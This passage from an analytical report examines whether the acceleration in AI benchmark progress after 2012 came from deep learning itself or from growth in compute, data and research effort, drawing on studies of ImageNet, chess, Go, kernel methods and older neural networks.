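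Chess is a useful comparison because its leading engines did not use deep learning until much later. AI Impacts examined the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress, though it found one worth four years in 2008. The absence of a large break in 2012 counts against explanations based on a change across all computing that year, such as faster chips.

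Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network for evaluating positions. Erdil and colleagues converted the engine's rating gains into an equivalent increase in speed, and the resulting series has a visible jump at that point. The input in their data is the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the engine's main distributed testing platform. The data leave out the computing used to train the network, as they do for AlphaGo. Even so, the timing of the advances in chess and Go links both to the arrival of neural networks rather than to a particular year.

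### Modelling AI progress as economic output

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, include labour as well as computing. They treat AI research as an industry whose output follows a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers and A is productivity. The exponents are elasticities, and because they add up to one, doubling both inputs doubles output. Douglas and Verstyuk based α on American industry accounts for 2017 rather than fitting it to the records. In those accounts, employees' pay made up about 80 percent of the value added by research and development firms. They assigned the remaining 20 percent to capital, so α is 0.20. For each output, they fitted only the average of log A, which moves the predicted line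 up or down without changing its slope.

For K, Douglas and Verstyuk added up private American investment in computers, converted it into operations per second at each year's prices and allowed for depreciation. For L, they counted people employed as computer scientists and systems analysts. They compared the model with six measures of output:

| Output | Observations | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents | 25 | 0.93 |
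| AI papers | 26 | 0.88 |
| Chess ratings | 22 | 0.79 |
| Index of machine-learning benchmarks | 14 | 0.73 |
| Penn Treebank (language modelling) | 9 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet | 12 | 0.66 |

R-squared is the share of variation the model explains. The benchmark index combines 8,858 task-dataset pairs and gives more weight to those with more published results. The last four measures, including chess, are mostly below the model's predictions in earlier years and above them in later years. Papers and patents show the opposite pattern.

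Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that faster growth in AI's computing power could explain the recent excess in the benchmarks, which might otherwise look like a break due to deep learning. They had assumed that AI received a constant share of all computing. They write that their model would fit the benchmark index and most other measures better if AI's computing power had instead grown from 2010 to 2022 as fast as the training compute of milestone systems in Sevilla and colleagues' data.

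Simple arithmetic supports them. Computing power in their main series doubles about every two years. With an elasticity of 0.20 and a constant number of researchers, output would double every ten years. If computing power doubled every six months instead, output would double every two and a half years. The machine-learning benchmarks in their study double every 2.5 to 3 years, so faster growth in computing power could explain all of the extra progress, even if methods improved no faster than before.

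That match depends heavily on which measure of AI's computing power is right. Douglas and Verstyuk also cite the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia, which rose from 3 percent of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 percent in 2022. If AI's share of computing also grew sixfold, the model's predicted output would be only 1.4 times higher by 2022, compared with about 12 times higher with growth at the milestone systems' rate. Nvidia's revenue probably understates the change, because graphics chips deliver more operations per dollar than ordinary processors. But the milestone systems probably overstate it, since the compute behind one leading system can grow faster than the field's total if laboratories put their resources into fewer, larger runs.

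The elasticity of 0.20 is also uncertain. Douglas and Verstyuk say it could be an upper bound, because the calculation assigns everything except pay to capital and ignores other inputs such as energy. Experiments with individual machine-learning models usually give elasticities between 0.05 and 0.15. At 0.10, doubling computing power every six months would double output every five years, leaving about half of the benchmarks' growth unexplained.

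Chess also makes the resource explanation less convincing. Its ratings grow about as fast as the machine-learning benchmarks in this study, yet much of the series comes from before 2010, when computing for AI had not begun to accelerate. Benchmarks may rise faster than papers and patents because of the scales that Douglas and Verstyuk chose. In that case, the amount by which benchmarks exceed the model's predictions would be weak evidence about both deep learning and its inputs.

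### Why the production model is a weak test for a break

The model is more useful as a check on long-run growth than as a test for a change around 2012. It uses an elasticity taken from outside the AI data, and its computing capital and labour inputs track the number of papers and patents quite well over five decades. This supports the view that inputs drive much of the field's growth, but doesn't show whether benchmark records began to respond differently to inputs once researchers adopted deep learning.

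The machine-learning series have almost no earlier trend to compare with. The Penn Treebank results come from a list covering 2014 to 2021, and ImageNet has only two contests before 2012. The benchmark index begins in 2009, when only 50 pairs of tasks and datasets were available, so it has about three years of sparse data before AlexNet. Douglas and Verstyuk themselves say that several decades of yearly observations, each closely related to the last, make a small sample, and nine to 14 observations make a much smaller one.

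The ImageNet series also uses the logarithm of top-5 accuracy instead of error, which hides most of the later acceleration. On that scale, the winning results improved by 0.03 in 2011, 0.12 in 2012 and about 0.05 a year from then until 2015. Apart from the 2012 jump, the yearly improvement therefore barely changed, while on the log-error scale it rose from 0.09 to 0.51. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, its logarithm could have risen by at most 0.33 from the 2010 result, however much computing the field used. Douglas and Verstyuk put all their outputs on a common scale before plotting them. If this stretches the ImageNet series to the size of the others, its R-squared measures only similarity of shape and is not evidence that the elasticity is right.

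The benchmark index rises when existing results improve, but also when researchers improve results on more benchmarks relative to the number added in the past year. More research activity can therefore raise the index even if each record improves at its old pace. Since many people entered the field after 2012, the index partly measures research effort, one of the inputs it is supposed to help adjust for.

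A high R-squared is also compatible with a break. The model has no term that could detect one, and two rising series can match well over decades even if one of them speeds up near the end. The computing series makes a break even harder to detect because it covers the whole American economy, most of which had little to do with AI. A sudden shift of computing into neural networks around 2010 would barely appear in it. The resulting gains would then show up as productivity in the model, as would gains from a better method.

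### The missing direct test

None of the studies described so far runs a regression that includes a 2012 break, training compute, dataset size and research effort. Thompson, Ge and Manso include only computing. Douglas and Verstyuk include computing and labour but not data. Erdil and Besiroglu include compute and data for individual systems, but they omit research effort and cover no systems from before AlexNet.

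Language modelling does not fill the gap in these studies, because the Penn Treebank list starts two years too late and the 231 models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* start in 2012. Neither of the two long-run studies reports a separate series for speech recognition. Speech would be a valuable addition because its leading laboratories turned to deep learning slightly before the ImageNet winners did, so if the method caused the break, the break should come earlier in speech. Testing this would require data on the older speech systems' computing power and training data as well as their error rates.

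Go is probably the closest to being ready for such a test. The data already link 104 observations of playing strength to computing power, many of them from before deep networks arrived. An analyst could add one term for programs with deep networks and another for the arrival of Monte Carlo tree search in 2006. The second term would measure how large a break an important non-neural method can produce, and so whether the break from deep networks was unusual. The hardest part would be adding the computing used in training and the number of games each program learned from. AlphaGo Zero generated its training games by playing against itself, so even its training data was a product of computing power.

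## How much can more researchers and more submissions explain?

Growth in research effort probably explains a modest part of the faster progress on ImageNet after 2012 and almost none of that year's jump. More researchers produce more ideas, which later systems build on, and this can speed up progress for years. More submissions also raise the best score by chance, even when the average submission is no better, but these gains soon become small.

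### The idea production function

Economists describe the first channel with an idea production function, which relates the growth of a technology to the amount of research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, applied this approach to several industries and to the American economy. Erdil and colleagues write the function as

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

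Here A is the level of technology, I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β measures how much harder each further proportional gain becomes as the technology advances.

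Research effort has a different role here than in the benchmark regression. In that equation, doubling effort raised the score once, as doubling compute would. In the idea production function, it raises the yearly pace, because ideas accumulate. When β is positive, solving the function for A gives

log A = (1/β) × log(total past research) + constant

where each year adds I^λ to the total. A regression on benchmark records should therefore use the running total of research, rather than the number of teams in each year. A constant number of researchers then makes slower and slower proportional progress, because each year adds a smaller share to the total.

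Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. In their best-known example, Moore's law, doubling chip density at the same pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), which disputes their approach, reports their finding that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves every 13 years.

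These exponents are hard to estimate even from the 67-year American series, and the record of an eight-year benchmark contest would be less informative still. Erdil and colleagues refitted the function to that series and found research input and the level of productivity so closely correlated (0.974) that the data held only about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations. They could not rule out that λ was zero, meaning that the measured research input had no effect at all.

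Whether productivity falls also depends on the scale used to measure it. According to the OECD, some economists object that constant research on crops has kept producing constant absolute gains in yield, which look like a decline only when expressed as growth rates. The choice of scale also changes the result for ImageNet. In 2013, 24 teams cut the winning error by 4.7 percentage points, and in 2014, 36 teams cut it by 5.0. The gain per team therefore fell by 29 percent when measured in percentage points but rose by 10 percent when measured in log error.

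### Research productivity in machine learning

In a 2020 dissertation, Tamay Besiroglu applied this kind of model to 93 machine-learning benchmarks. He found that returns fell sharply as researchers were added, although researchers also gained from past progress. Research productivity fell by 4 to 26 percent, depending on the subfield and the model. If these are yearly rates, productivity halves every 2 to 17 years. A single rate for each subfield cannot show whether productivity changed in 2012.

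Productivity per researcher can fall because a field becomes crowded, even if good ideas are as easy to find as before. *Position* (2024), an argument for publishing negative results in machine learning, attributes part of the field's inefficiency to researchers repeating experiments that have already failed for others. Productivity may also fall because newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?* reports signs that this "burden of knowledge" is growing in AI, but notes that extra resources could offset it.

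The contest's winning error improved by 0.09 log units in 2011 and by an average of 0.45 a year in 2013 and 2014, about five times as much. Participation rose from about five teams a year in 2011 and 2012 to an average of 30 in the next two years. If research productivity stayed constant, this sixfold growth would be enough to explain the faster progress. If productivity fell by 26 percent a year, effort would have had to grow about elevenfold to produce the same speedup.

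But the sixfold figure probably exaggerates the growth in research. Measured from the 2010 contest, which had 11 teams, participation less than tripled. Erdil and colleagues also warn that in a new field, narrow measures of research effort can grow much faster than broad ones because the narrow measures start from a lower base. Many of the teams that joined in 2013 and 2014 had presumably worked on computer vision before, so their entry increased the number of teams more than the amount of research in the field.

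Adding researchers also seems to increase progress much less than proportionally. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated an idea production function for two computer-vision tasks, using models published between 2012 and 2021. They related each model's improvement over the earlier systems that researchers in the area commonly used as baselines to the model's compute and the "human capital" of the team that built it. They measured human capital with a neural network, trained on 49,251 machine-learning papers, that summarised authors' track records in one number, chosen to predict later citations and the quality of the journal or conference.

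| Task | Models | Elasticity to human capital | Elasticity to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (ImageNet) | 96 | 0.25–0.35 | 0.11–0.14 |
| Object detection (MS COCO) | 40 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.25 |
| Both together | 136 | 0.28–0.30 | 0.15–0.18 |

The ranges come from versions of the model with and without a time trend. These are elasticities of improvement size, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier elasticities of the error rate.

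If the elasticity for human capital is in the ImageNet range, sixfold growth in research effort would make progress 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast. The yearly improvement would rise from 0.09 to between 0.14 and 0.17, and that rise is 14 to 22 percent of the actual increase. This estimate is rough because the elasticity comes from comparing stronger teams with weaker ones, which may miss what teams learn from one another in a larger field. Such learning would make a growing field account for more than 22 percent of the increase.

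In the same study, teams with the same compute and human capital made larger improvements over time, which also gives some reason to doubt that image classification was getting harder. That trend could reflect better methods or tools, or baselines that had fallen further behind the best systems. Besiroglu and colleagues' data start in 2012, so they can't be used to tell whether researchers became more productive when they switched to neural networks.

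### The best of many attempts

The effect of extra submissions is easier to calculate. Suppose that N teams make independent attempts and that their scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Measure each score in standard deviations above the average. If Φ(x) is the probability that one attempt scores below x, the probability that all of them do is Φ(x)^N. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the best score, and its average is

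E(N) = ∫ x × N × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve and the integral covers all values of x. Calculating it numerically gives these values:

| Number of attempts | Expected best (standard deviations above the average) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 11 | 1.59 |
| 15 | 1.74 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 36 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

More submissions can raise a record early on, but they are a poor explanation for a lasting increase in the rate of progress. If scores are normally distributed, the best of N attempts usually lies near the score that one attempt in N exceeds. The upper tail of the distribution shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2), so that score grows roughly with the square root of 2 log N. Going from 15 to 30 attempts raises the expected best score by 0.31 standard deviations, while going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only 0.73. Even if the number of attempts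 doubled every year, each year's gain would be smaller than the last.

The eight Fisher-vector entries of 2012 and the smaller system from Xerox and INRIA give a rough idea of how much the older systems varied. The error rates of these nine entries have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, or 8 percent of their average.

Between 2012 and 2014, participation rose from about five teams to 36, which raises the expected best result by 0.96 standard deviations. If teams' errors had a standard deviation of 8 percent, the winning error would fall by about 7 percent. It actually fell by 59 percent, from 16.4 to 6.7 percent. The new teams may have varied more than the Fisher-vector entries did, but chance alone could explain the whole fall only if a team one standard deviation worse than average had about 2.5 times the average team's error.

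Counting the 123 entries of 2014 instead of the 36 teams raises the expected best score by less than half a standard deviation, and even this overstates the gain because entries from one team usually share most of their design. Teams also copy one another, so their scores are correlated. If the correlation between any two teams' scores is ρ, the benefit of taking the best one is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 36 teams should score only about as high as the best of nine independent teams.

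Copying also has the opposite effect over time, because teams that adopt the last winner's design raise the average score in the next round, and with it the likely best score. By 2013, for example, new entrants could start from AlexNet. The best-of-N formula leaves out this improvement, which belongs to the first channel, the spread of ideas.

Chance explains even less of AlexNet's lead in 2012. Among ten independent attempts, the best beats the second best by 0.54 standard deviations on average, or about one percentage point given the spread of the older systems. AlexNet beat the runner-up's error rate of 26.2 percent by 9.8 points. Its error was about five standard deviations below the older entries' average, so matching it would take an expected few million attempts of the same kind. That estimate depends heavily on errors following a normal curve even far out in the tail, but no plausible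 number of submissions comes close to it.

Luck more plausibly matters in the choice of method. A larger field has more people willing to try an unpopular approach, and one of them may find something much better than the usual designs. This could well be how neural networks survived until 2012. But growth in the contest can't explain why AlexNet appeared when it did, since participation rose only afterwards.

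### What a series of records looks like

One can also test the chance explanation without assuming a normal distribution. If every team's error were an independent draw from the same distribution, the probability that a contest sets a new record would equal its share of all attempts so far. With five teams each in 2011 and 2012, those probabilities are 31 percent for 2011, 24 percent for 2012, 53 percent for 2013 and 44 percent for 2014. The chance of a new record in all four years would be about 2 percent, so the distribution of scores almost certainly improved over the period.

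*Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) makes a similar argument for many benchmarks at once. If attempts arrive at a constant rate and their results are drawn from an unchanging distribution, new records should become rarer very quickly. A record in the top 10 percent of the distribution takes about ten attempts to beat. The new record is typically in the top 5 percent and takes about 20. On average, the wait grows by a factor of about 2.7 with each record.

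Waiting times between records in machine learning stay roughly constant or grow slowly. The most-improved benchmark in Erdil and Sevilla's data has 14 successive records. If the distribution of results never changed, the expected number of records would reach 14 only after about 700,000 attempts. Exponential growth in attempts could also keep waiting times constant, but Erdil and Sevilla point out that an analyst who can freely choose both the distribution and the growth in attempts can fit any series of records. Estimating how much extra submissions contributed therefore requires a separate count of attempts as well as the records.

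Their main analysis examines the size of improvements, using 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks up to November 2021 and 1,731 world records from 25 categories of speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible. In both fields, improvements tend to shrink as records accumulate. According to their fitted curves, the tenth improvement is typically about 27 percent as large as the first in machine learning and 12 percent as large in speedrunning. Their model of the machine-learning records predicted the next record with an average error of 10.6 percent, compared with 16.9 percent for a forecast of no change. The data were too sparse to establish the exact shape of the decline.

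ImageNet went against this pattern because its improvements grew. AlexNet improved the record by 0.57 in log-odds, the scale that Erdil and Sevilla use. Under their fitted model, a benchmark's second improvement has a median of about 0.14 and about a 12 percent chance of being at least as large as AlexNet's. The jump was therefore large but not extraordinary for a machine-learning record. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) likewise found that benchmark gains often come in unforeseen bursts.

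The sustained pace is more unusual than the jump. The winning improvements from 2012 to 2015 averaged about five times the model's medians, and the model gives roughly a 1 percent chance of a run that strong. The true chance is probably higher, because a yearly contest can merge several smaller records into one large step, while a continuously updated leaderboard lists them separately. Speedrunning progress also sometimes shifts suddenly from slow to fast, but only a few of the 25 categories show such a break, and none appears to show two. Lasting acceleration can therefore happen without neural networks, but it is not the usual result of repeated attempts at a record.

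### Who sets the records

Counting teams treats all attempts as equally likely to succeed. In *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021) used about 2,000 results on 25 benchmarks to examine who improves records. They grouped researchers and institutions into communities, using links that went beyond joint authorship. Communities were more likely to improve a benchmark's record if they spanned several institutions, kept returning to the benchmark or were "hybrid". Hybrid communities include both universities and companies, according to the European Commission's account of the study.

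These findings suggest that a test of the 2012 break should distinguish newcomers from experienced groups and, where possible, companies from universities. If the entrants after 2012 included more well-connected groups, a simple count would understate the growth in effective effort. But the findings don't show that persistence causes success. Groups that keep returning have more chances to set a record, and groups that do well have more reason to return. Company laboratories may also do better because they have more compute. If so, treating their participation as extra research effort would count that compute twice.

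Martínez-Plumed and colleagues caution that their results may not extend beyond the benchmarks they chose. AlexNet doesn't fit the pattern very well, since its three authors all worked at one university. Microsoft's winning entry in 2015 came from a company laboratory. A new record can also change what other groups do, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call it a watershed for many members of a community.

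### Repeated tuning on the same test

Submissions can also raise a record without making any system better. If researchers repeatedly compare designs on the same test images and keep the best, they may select designs that happen to suit those images. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes how statisticians advise keeping test sets locked away, while machine-learning researchers put them online for anyone to use.

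The random choice of test images moves a score by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Under the best-of-N formula, the best of 100 equally good and unrelated systems would therefore score about 0.25 points above its true accuracy. Teams that adjusted their designs after every result could gain more, so a fresh test set is a better check than the formula.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, collected new test images for CIFAR-10, following the original procedure as closely as they could. A broad range of deep learning models lost 4 to 10 percent of accuracy on the new images. But newer and more accurate models lost less than older ones, when one would expect them to lose more if years of tuning had produced the gains.

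Recht and colleagues then did the same for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Accuracy again fell on the new images, but the ranking of the models barely changed. Each percentage point gained on the original test corresponded to a gain of more than one point on the new test. The original scores therefore overstated accuracy on new images but, if anything, understated the improvement from earlier to later models.

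## Would older methods have gained as much from the same inputs?

In image recognition, older methods probably would not have gained as much from the same inputs. The methods that deep learning displaced improved with more data and computing, but in most tests their gains soon became small. Older neural networks made better use of new inputs on simple images but still fell well short on ImageNet.

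Adjusting a record for inputs means subtracting what the extra inputs contributed, which depends on the method that used them. The elasticities in the earlier ImageNet calculations all come from neural networks, but estimating what the record would have been without deep learning requires the elasticities of rival methods.

The 2012 contest results allow a rough estimate of how much Fisher vectors gained from compute. The Xerox and INRIA team's larger system described each image with about 16 times as many numbers as its smaller one and had 19 percent lower error. If compute grows in proportion to the length of the description, the elasticity is about 0.076, half of Erdil and Besiroglu's 0.154. At that elasticity, faster compute growth would explain about a fifth of the slope change on ImageNet instead of two-fifths.

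If the team's compute had grown at the field's rate for three more years, its error would have fallen from 27.1 percent to about 19 percent by 2015. The winner that year had an error of 3.57 percent. Matching AlexNet would have required several hundred times the compute the team used in 2012. These estimates are based on two entries by one team and on the assumption that the gains would not run out, which later experiments tested.

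### Hand-designed detectors with ten times the data

In *Do We Need More Training Data?*, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015) examined the leading approach to object detection before deep learning. Their detectors used HOG features, which are hand-designed summaries of the edge directions in each part of an image. A support vector machine learned a template of these features for each object, and the detector slid the template across the image to find matches. A detector could use a mixture of templates to cover different views of an object.

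The team collected about ten times the usual training data for 11 categories of the PASCAL benchmark, with 81,075 labelled objects instead of 6,167. They scored detectors by average precision, which approaches 100 percent as a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. Average precision improved only slightly beyond about 100 examples per template and ten templates.

However, average precision kept rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples, though very slowly. Even for motorbikes, the category that improved fastest, reaching 95 percent would take about 10^12 examples, and a score that high may be unattainable with these features, regardless of the amount of data.

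Improving the method while keeping the same features helped more than adding data. Deformable part models let the parts of a template move relative to each other, so they can recognise arrangements that never appeared in training. On faces, rigid templates reached 76 percent with 900 examples, while a part model reached 91 percent with fewer than 200. Zhu and colleagues estimate that rigid templates would need about 10^10 faces to match it. But people had marked the facial landmarks for that part model. A part model that learned its parts without those labels reached only 79 percent, so most of the advantage depended on the extra labelling.

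Their experiments also show how easily such a test can be unfair to an old method. With standard settings, some detectors got worse when they received more data. For each size of training set, the team had to retune the penalty that keeps a model from fitting quirks of its training examples. A researcher who ran the software of 2010 on the data of 2015 without retuning it would underestimate what the old method could do.

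At least one older detector kept improving as its training data grew. *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models* (2015) reports results for two older detectors trained on between 1 and 100 percent of a training set. Part models improved modestly. EE-SVM, also built on support vector machines, improved throughout that range but remained less accurate than the part models.

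HOG features may have limited the older detectors. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), people did the detector's job using only pictures reconstructed from these features. Averaged over 25 people per image window, their judgments did as well as the part model on cars and slightly better on chairs. If people can't find the car in such a picture, the features have probably discarded information that a classifier needs. People have little practice with these pictures, though, so a machine might do better. Such a limit would favour the complements account, because a method could escape it by learning its own features from pixels but not by using a larger classifier on fixed features.

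*HEp-2 Cell Image Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) compares methods for classifying microscope images of cells, with and without extra training images made by altering the originals. The extra images raised the accuracy of Fisher vectors and a similar hand-designed method by about 4 percentage points. The convolutional network gained more, and it beat the hand-designed methods only with the extra images. The paper attributes this to large networks being harder to train than simpler models when examples are scarce. The complements account predicts this result, though it comes from one small field.

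### Kernel methods with millions of examples

Support vector machines are one kind of kernel method, which classifies an example by its similarity to the training examples. The standard versions compute the similarity of every pair of training examples, or about 1.6 trillion pairs for ImageNet's 1.28 million images. Doubling the data quadruples the number of pairs, but only doubles the computation needed for one training pass through a neural network. Older methods gained less from large datasets partly because training on them took too much computation.

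Lu, May and colleagues (2014), in *How to Scale Up Kernel Methods*, approximated the pairwise similarities instead of computing them directly. They gave each example a long list of random features, generated so that multiplying two lists together gives roughly the similarity of the two examples. An ordinary linear classifier can then learn from these lists. They trained on 7 to 10 million examples, often with 50,000 features each, and their largest models had hundreds of millions of parameters.

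Lu and colleagues report that their kernel models approached or surpassed deep networks on four large image and speech benchmarks. This is the best evidence that a displaced method could have used the new inputs well. But deep networks kept an advantage in some comparisons. *Kernel Approximation Methods for Speech Recognition* (2017) compares the two on four speech datasets and describes its techniques as narrowing the gap.

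These kernel models also differed somewhat from the old method, since they needed new ways to train in parallel and to combine several kernels. If the field had stayed with kernels after 2012, many more people would have worked on such improvements, so an experiment that runs an old kernel method on modern computers leaves out some of the progress kernels would have made.

The choice of kernel also matters a great deal. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports an error on CIFAR-10 of around 40 percent for a classic kernel and 10 percent for one derived from very wide convolutional networks. Computing the similarities between images on a graphics processor took less than a minute for the classic kernel and about 300 hours for the convolutional one.

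Adlam and colleagues then trained three network-derived kernels on up to five million images. The test loss (a measure of how far predictions are from the right answers) fell as a power of the number of images for all three, and it fell faster for the convolutional kernels than for the one derived from a plain network. In the Baidu experiments, by contrast, different designs had almost the same data elasticity. So kernels can keep improving over a large range of data, but the best results here depend on structure borrowed from neural networks, and no contestant in 2011 had that structure in kernel form.

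### Older neural networks with newer inputs

Deep learning descends directly from the neural networks that existed before 2012. Tests of those older networks can therefore help show whether compute, data and research effort explain the progress, but they don't show how rival methods would have done with the same inputs.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) ran the cleanest experiment of this kind in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. They trained a plain multilayer perceptron, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, using ordinary backpropagation and the S-shaped activation functions of the 1990s. They added a graphics card, which ran the training calculations about 40 times faster than a standard processor, and a new set of slightly distorted digits for every training pass. They tested the network on MNIST's 10,000 test digits.

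| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44 |

The most accurate network took 4.9 times as long to train as the smallest one, and its error was 29 percent lower, an elasticity of about 0.21. The longest run would have taken around six months on an ordinary processor. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that better hardware may matter more than better algorithms, though they expected methods that combine both to prevail in the future.

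The best previous results were 0.39 and 0.40 percent, both from more complex methods. The plain network's margin of 0.04 points is only four digits out of 10,000, which is weak evidence that it was better. Comparing it with an earlier plain network is more informative, because a 2003 perceptron with one hidden layer of 800 units had an error of 0.70 percent. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reports that the same team reached 0.31 percent a year after the plain network's result by combining several such networks.

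Small, centred digits are an easy test, and the plain perceptron does much worse on photographs. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained perceptrons on ImageNet with several modern additions, including residual connections and a 2023 optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights). After 5,000 passes through ImageNet's own images, their best perceptron reached 31.7 percent top-1 accuracy. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, reached 69.7 percent.

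They also tried far more data, first training a perceptron with 124 million weights on about 12 million images from the larger ImageNet collection. It then reached 95.5 percent on CIFAR-10 but only 51.5 percent on ImageNet, even with predictions averaged over 100 crops of each test image. Counting its operations gives about 7 × 10^18 FLOP for the initial training, or 15 times AlexNet's compute. It also trained on nine times as many images as AlexNet, but its ImageNet accuracy was still below AlexNet's roughly 60 percent.

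The perceptron was at a disadvantage beyond its design because it received images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, while ResNet-18 received them at their original resolution. But the design plausibly explains much of the gap. Unlike a convolutional network, a perceptron has to learn separately what an object looks like in each position, and it would learn equally well if someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way.

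Bachmann and colleagues found that the perceptrons' error fell predictably as a power of compute, with exponents between 0.12 and 0.35 on three benchmarks. Most of any extra compute was best used for more examples, whereas Transformers do best when the number of examples and network size grow equally. Convolution therefore seems to have worked partly as a substitute for data.

Data augmentation, the use of altered copies of the training images, had the opposite relationship with data. These are the CIFAR-10 errors of perceptrons with the same basic design:

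| Training data | Error without augmentation (percent) | Error with augmentation (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 41.9 | 24.6 |
| 12 million other images first | 30.1 | 8.5 |

If each change had cut the error by the same proportion in combination as it did alone, the combined error would have been about 17.7 percent. The actual error was half that. The networks also trained for different lengths of time, so augmentation and data may not account for the whole improvement, but the gap is large enough that assigning each a fixed share of it seems arbitrary.

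### A 1989 network with newer methods

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran the reverse experiment in a 2022 blog post, which Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now"* (2023) adapted for teaching. He rebuilt the small convolutional network that LeCun and colleagues trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The 1989 network had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. The original data seem to be lost, so Karpathy used the same number of MNIST digits, shrunk to the same size. His copy misread 4.09 percent of 2,007 test digits, fairly close to the original's 5.0 percent.

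He then added newer techniques one after another, keeping the images and the size of the network the same.

| Change, added to all earlier ones | Passes through the data | Test error (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 4.09 |
| Modern way of scoring the outputs during training | 23 | 4.38 |
| Modern optimiser | 23 | 3.59 |
| Images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 2.19 |
| Dropout and ReLUs | 80 | 1.59 |

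Together the changes cut the error by 61 percent. The shifted images produced the largest reduction. Shifting images is simple and needs no new theory, but Karpathy found no mention of it in the 1989 paper.

The final version used more compute than the original because it trained for about 3.5 times as many passes. But Karpathy found that longer training alone barely helped the original network. The extra compute became useful only with the new techniques, so it makes little sense to credit it with a separate part of the gain. Longer training would have been a serious burden in 1989, when the original run took three days, whereas Karpathy's laptop finished that run in about 90 seconds.

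Next he raised the number of training images to 50,000.

| Methods | Error with 7,291 images (percent) | Error with 50,000 images (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 4.09 | 2.74 |
| Modern | 1.59 | 1.25 |

The new methods alone reduced the log error by 0.94, and the new data alone reduced it by 0.40. Together they reduced it by 1.19, less than the sum of 1.34. In this case methods and data partly substituted for each other, probably because dropout, shifted images and additional images all reduce overfitting. This is weak evidence against a general rule that newer methods gain more from extra data. The best network made only about 25 mistakes, so a handful more or fewer would change the pattern.

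Experiments on a network this small also cannot measure the value of methods that need scale. Karpathy noted that residual connections and batch normalization mainly help much larger networks. He also tried a miniature Vision Transformer, a newer design that has outperformed convolutional networks when both were trained on enormous datasets. With about the same number of weights and operations as the 1989 network, it did worse.

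### Compute-equivalent gain as a function of scale

Researchers often express the value of a better method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given performance. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold figure for ImageNet is one example. A single factor is enough only if the gain is the same at every scale. Otherwise the gain is a function f(C), where the new method needs compute C/f(C) to match the old method's performance at compute C.

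Suppose that two methods have these error rates, in percent, where C is compute as a multiple of some starting amount:

old method: error = 30 × C^(−0.05)

new method: error = 25 × C^(−0.15)

| Method | Error at C = 1 (percent) | Error at C = 100 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 30.0 | 23.8 |
| New | 25.0 | 12.5 |

Setting the two errors equal gives f(C) ≈ 3.4 × C^(2/3). The new method is worth a 3.4-fold increase in compute at the starting scale and a 73-fold increase at a hundred times that scale, even though the method itself has not changed.

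Adopting the new method and using 100 times the compute together improve the log error by 0.87. The method alone would have improved it by 0.18 and the compute alone by 0.23. The other 0.46, more than half the total, appears only when both change. Compute's share of the credit is therefore 26 percent if it is added before the method and 79 percent if it is added after. Shapley values divide the joint part equally, which is a convention rather than a finding from the data.

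Adjusting a benchmark record for inputs involves the same choice. Subtracting the effect of inputs using the old method's elasticity credits the joint gain to the method, while using the new method's elasticity credits it to compute. The usual ImageNet adjustment uses the new method's elasticity. It therefore estimates how much of neural networks' progress came from extra compute, but underestimates how much the field would have lost by staying with Fisher vectors.

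### The Transformer's growing advantage

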